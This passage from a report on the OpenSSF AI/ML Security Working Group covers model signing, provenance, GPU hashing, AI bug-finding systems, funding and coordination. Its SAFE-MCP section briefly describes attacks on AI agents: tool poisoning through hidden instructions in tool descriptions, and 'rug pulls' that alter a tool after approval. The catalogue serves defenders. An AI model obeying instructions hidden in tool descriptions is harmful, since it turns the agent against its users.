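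The same release restored the ability to check test-format signatures already in production, but not to create new ones. That episode is one reason Maruseac wants later formats to work with both older and newer versions of the tools.

### One file for many attestations

Compatibility will matter for version 2, which is meant to handle many attestations about one model. At present, each signature file can hold only one set of claims. ralphbean gave the example of a hypothetical model that passes from its producer through Hugging Face to a company that uses it. The producer signs the model and adds a record of how it was built and a list of its components. Hugging Face signs the files it received. At the company, the security team adds its own signature and a summary of its checks, the internal registry signs the model, and a quality team adds test results. The model's two files then have eight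 signature and attestation files beside them.

ralphbean proposed putting them all in one JSONL file, a text file in which each line is a separate record. Each line would hold one signed attestation, and anyone could add another at the end. OpenSSF reported the proposal to the TAC in early 2026 as the group's own.

Maruseac later warned that someone could delete a line from the JSONL file and that some tools wouldn't understand every kind of claim. An attacker can delete a separate file just as easily. Deletion can also be legitimate, because a company may want to drop attestations it doesn't need. If the producer's signature covered all the attestations, the company would have to keep every one or discard the signature too.

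ralphbean's remedy of requiring particular attestations works for good news, such as a passed security scan. It works less well for bad news, because a user who has never heard of a failed scan won't notice that someone has removed it.

In July 2026 the contributors still hadn't agreed on a format, and Maruseac said version 2 couldn't be released until they had implemented one. He expected version 1.2 sooner. He wants version 2 to accept existing signatures and allow new kinds of claims, such as a statement that one model is a quantized copy of another. Liu and Tsai's results suggest that other people could test such a statement only if it also recorded the exact settings. He also wants to sign datasets and the instruction files that AI agents use, which should need few changes because the library already treats a model as a folder of files.

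Sigstore is also preparing for post-quantum signatures, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. Sigstore (2025) planned to let users experiment with the ML-DSA algorithm before changing its public service. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* presents a design for handling the much larger post-quantum keys and signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms in their joint statement of 5 December 2026 on weaknesses in widely used cryptography, so the statement can't be used to judge whether current OMS signatures are at risk.

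## The group's other projects and the companies behind them

In its report to the TAC for the first quarter of 2026, the working group listed five SIGs, four of them new, alongside the model-signing project. Two work on the supply chain for models, one on AI agents, one on automated bug-finding, and one on the economics of open-source security. The report doesn't name their leads, and OpenSSF's other pages confirm leads for only the SIG on agents.

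### Model histories and faster hashing

An OMS signature covers a model's finished files. The SIG for end-to-end model provenance wants a verifiable record of the whole process that produced them. It plans to extend Intel's Project Atlas and connect the result to OMS. It is also working out how to apply SLSA to models, which tend to have longer histories than ordinary software. Checking every step back to the original data could be slow, so the SIG is looking at two formats, VSA and SVR, that summarise earlier checks. A user who trusts a summary could then skip repeating the checks it covers.

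The SIG for GPU-based model integrity is a collaboration between Intel and Purdue University. GPUs are the processors that do most AI computation. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs explain that large models increasingly move directly between GPUs, but signing tools rely on the computer's main processor for hashing, so the data has to go through it. Their design hashes the model on the GPU and arranges the hashes in a tree. When one part of the model changes, the GPU recomputes only that part's hash and the ones above it. At Purdue, Ghodsi (2025) and a co-author developed Sentry, which signs and verifies models and datasets on GPUs.

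The SIG's code was at an early stage in June 2026. The repository for OpenSSF's *gpu-hashlib* had three commits and no releases. The library worked on Intel GPUs, but the NVIDIA part was only an outline, and AMD and Apple hardware was out of scope. This fell short of the "vendor-agnostic API" described in the programme of Open Source Summit North America a month earlier. The library also handled only SHA hashes, while the signing library had supported BLAKE3, a faster alternative, since late 2025.

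It isn't clear how many users need GPU hashing. In Kliukovkin's download test, hashing files as they arrived added almost no overhead. GPU hashing would probably help more when a model is already on fast storage, or when a developer signs many checkpoints during training.

The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026) announced both SIGs in March without naming a lead, and the GPU repository still had placeholders for the leads' names. Marcela Melara is the most visible candidate because she co-wrote the Intel paper and joined both co-leads on the May panel, though speaking on the panel doesn't establish that she leads a SIG. She also sits on the TAC, according to OpenSSF's September 2025 slides, so she helps oversee a group she contributes to.

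### Attacks on AI agents

Many AI agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to data and outside tools, such as a file reader or a payment service. The SAFE-MCP SIG catalogues ways to attack systems that use MCP. Sarah Evans of Dell and Frederick Kautz, a security architect, lead the SIG, and Bishnu Bista is a third maintainer. It grew out of a presentation to the working group about a project in Kautz's own GitHub account. People from the OpenID Foundation, the security non-profit OWASP and the agent framework AGNTCY also take part.

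The catalogue follows MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used list of attackers' methods. The June 2026 version, OpenSSF's *SAF-MCP*, has 14 tactics, which are attackers' goals such as getting in or stealing data. It gives a total of 85 techniques under these tactics, but its table contains 86. The first tactic, reconnaissance, has no techniques yet.

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads but the user never sees. In a "rug pull", a tool's definition changes after the user has approved it. A signature on the approved definition could expose a rug pull, but it wouldn't stop tool poisoning by an attacker who signs their own tool.

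Kautz explained the SIG's purpose in *Securing Agentic AI in Practice*, an OpenSSF talk from March 2026. He argued that defenders had no shared terms for variants of prompt injection or for agents attacking other agents. The catalogue also links its entries to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's list of security controls, so a company can compare an attack with the protections it already has. This makes the catalogue useful as a checklist, but it doesn't show which attacks are common or how well the proposed defences work.

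The SIG has been changing its name and scope. Its catalogue was called SAFE-MCP in April 2026 and SAF-MCP by June. The working group had told the TAC that the new name would reflect work beyond MCP, including AI code editors and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, though the name still contains "MCP". The SIG is also turning its defensive advice into a specification, and in June it adopted a specification licence for new contributions to that part.

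A related project applies signing to agents directly. Under A2A, an agent identifies itself with an "agent card", which an attacker could fake. The developers of a tool for signing these cards demonstrated it to the working group and then donated it to Sigstore.

### Finding and fixing bugs

The Cyber Reasoning Systems SIG works on the other half of the group's mission, using AI to secure ordinary software. A cyber reasoning system finds a vulnerability, confirms it and writes a patch without human help. Seven teams built such systems for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and then released the code. But Chin, Kim and colleagues found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven were largely unusable by anyone else, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed.

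Their solution is a framework, also called OSS-CRS, that runs on a user's own computers or in the cloud. Developers build each system once to a common interface, and users can then combine several systems and limit how much each spends on AI models. The framework works with any project set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software.

OSS-CRS joined OpenSSF in April 2026. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that Team Atlanta, which won the contest, had used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including PHP and memcached. The researchers also reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong even though they had passed every automated check. Choosing among patches from several systems matched or beat the best single system, but didn't eliminate wrong patches. OpenSSF therefore wants people to check reports and patches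 before they reach maintainers.

Andrew Chin, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, leads Team Atlanta's work with OpenSSF. OpenSSF's *Apply Now* (2026) lists him as the mentor for OSS-CRS and offers two newcomers the chance to build a new system in early 2027. These roles don't establish that he leads the SIG. Besides OSS-CRS, the SIG brought in FuzzingBrain, which OpenSSF had accepted by the time of the group's report, and it hopes to combine more of the contest's tools into one system. On OpenSSF's podcast in February 2026, Christopher Robinson and Jeff Diecks discussed how contest teams later found bugs in the Linux kernel and the printing system CUPS.

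The OSS Economics SIG is older, but the group's report lists no results from it yet. Ecosyste.ms' *ossf/ai-ml-security issues and pull requests* includes an early 2025 issue in which a GitHub user called 0xAverageUser proposed the SIG, but that doesn't establish who leads it. The SIG changed direction after the maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, had both good and bad experiences with AI-written bug reports. It now wants to measure the economic value of AI security agents. This is worth measuring because an agent that finds real bugs can still take up more of maintainers' time than it saves.

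### Guides and courses

The group produced most of its published guidance with OpenSSF's Best Practices Working Group. The first was a guide to writing instructions that make AI code assistants produce safer code. People from Microsoft, Google and Red Hat contributed to it, according to OpenSSF's one-page summary, *AI/ML Security Working Group*. The two groups also developed *Secure AI/ML-Driven Software Development* (LFEL1012), a free course that opened on 16 October 2025. David A. Wheeler of OpenSSF announced both the guide and the course at a tech talk, according to OpenSSF's account.

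The white paper on MLSecOps is more clearly the group's own. MLSecOps means building security into each stage of developing and running a model. Evans said in the podcast interview *Securing AI* that the group was writing the paper with Ericsson, an OpenSSF member. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates Global Momentum, AI/ML Security Initiatives and Golden Egg Award Winners* reports that the paper matches OWASP's ten main machine-learning threats to the stages where they arise and points readers to tools such as Sigstore.

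The group's role in the AI security eBook, *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, is less clear. The group's official page lists it as a resource, but the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members, Added AI Security Resources* (2026) attributes it to OpenSSF and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, and doesn't mention the working group.

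In October 2026 the two working groups released a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. Wheeler, who had wanted the working group to start with this subject in 2023, introduced it for OpenSSF (2026). He recommends finding possible vulnerabilities and confirming them in separate steps, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real bugs. He also recommends running the AI several times, keeping it in a sandbox, and having people review its patches. The advice on human review fits the OSS-CRS results well. The guide avoids advice tied to particular products, so it should stay useful longer.

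LFD126, a course based on the guide, was open for enrolment by 4 December. Early in the year the group had planned a different course, on how to build AI into software securely.

OpenSSF's staff do a good deal of this work, so the working group's volunteers shouldn't get sole credit for everything OpenSSF publishes on AI. Wheeler writes and announces guidance. Robinson, the chief architect, moderated the May panel, and Laura Guazzelli is security architect for AI. Diecks, who handles much of the public communication about OSS-CRS, works for the Linux Foundation.

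### Who pays and who takes part

A member company pays to belong to OpenSSF as a whole, not to the working group, which is open to everyone. In 2025 OpenSSF had 117 member organisations in 16 industries, and more than 267 active contributors from 112 organisations. These two sets of organisations may overlap only partly. OpenSSF announced three new members in March 2026, five in May and three in November, but adding these to 117 would not give the current total if any members have left.

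Most of the group's visible leaders work for a few large companies. The co-leads work at Microsoft and OpenAI, and Evans works at Dell. Intel does much of the provenance and GPU work, while Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer did much of the signing work. Universities have a larger role than they did in 2023. Purdue works on GPU hashing, and most of the OSS-CRS researchers are at Georgia Tech, although two are affiliated with Microsoft.

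Companies don't seem to need a seat on OpenSSF's governing board to have influence in the group. Microsoft, Google, Dell, Ericsson, IBM and Red Hat all had seats in 2025, but Intel, NVIDIA and OpenAI did not. Microsoft has the closest connection to the board because Mark Russinovich, who chaired it in 2025, is Azure's chief technology officer, and White works in his office.

Meeting time is harder to compare because the group's GitHub repository has attendance lists only for 2023, with links to separate documents for the next two years. The working group and the SAFE-MCP SIG each meet every two weeks, the joint meeting with other bodies is also every two weeks, and the signing project meets monthly. Someone who attended all of these would have about seven or eight meetings a month, not counting the other SIGs. That is much easier for people whose employers pay for their time.

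Money from AI companies mostly goes to work outside the group. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These are five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind. OpenSSF manages the money with Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, to help maintainers deal with the many bug reports that AI produces. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project warned in the announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve this problem.

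The grants went to OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, so they aren't the working group's budget. In its report for the same quarter, the group told the TAC that it planned no funding requests. The TAC also has its own smaller fund for OpenSSF's technical projects. That fund grew from $100,000 for five proposals in 2024 to $663,248 for fourteen in 2025.

### A meeting point among many groups

The worry about duplication that delayed the group's approval in 2023 has since become more relevant. In early 2026 the group told the TAC that new AI security bodies kept starting while others wound down. Its answer was to make itself "the central place" for news from all of them. The fortnightly meeting serves this purpose and includes CoSAI, the SPDX group that works on AI bills of materials (lists of the data and components in an AI system), and others.

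OpenSSF (2026) announced in November that it had joined Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC), whose members want consistent standards and definitions for AI security. One of MOSAIC's main goals is to create a standard map of what each participating initiative does. OpenSSF as a whole is the member, so the working group doesn't automatically have a role.

The Open Secure AI Alliance is a separate Linux Foundation project. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that it formed in July. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). That is more than OpenSSF had in 2025. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes its goal as a set of open models and tools for defenders.

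The alliance also has a proposal called SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange), which is separate from the SAFE-MCP SIG. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a system in which companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, much as pilots report to NASA's aviation safety scheme. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped draft the proposal. SAFE-MCP catalogues techniques that could be used to attack agents, and SAFE's incident reports might show which of them attackers really use.

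Some evidence supports the group's claim to be a meeting point. CoSAI recommended the group's signing format instead of writing a competing one. OWASP joined the SAFE-MCP SIG, and the tool for signing agent cards went to Sigstore, which already had most of the relevant expertise. The group's founders had considered merging with the security committee of LF AI & Data, which later joined OpenSSF in supporting a 2026 survey on AI and software security.

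But the work still overlaps, because CoSAI members are extending SLSA to machine learning while the provenance SIG is studying how to apply it there. When the group reported to the TAC in early 2026, it had not yet contacted the Agentic AI Foundation, another Linux Foundation project, although it expected that body's work to affect both SAFE-MCP and the tool for signing agent cards. The group's overview of the field was also unfinished in the October 2025 copy of its repository (OpenSSF, *AI/ML Security Working Group*), where the executive summary and the page on AI threats each contained only a heading.

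Regular meetings can prevent accidental duplication, but the group cannot force existing bodies to merge or stop anyone from starting a new one. Its approach has worked best on signing, where the co-leads take part in both OpenSSF and CoSAI and there was working code to share. Work on agents involves more organisations and has no equivalent shared product yet, so duplication is more likely there.
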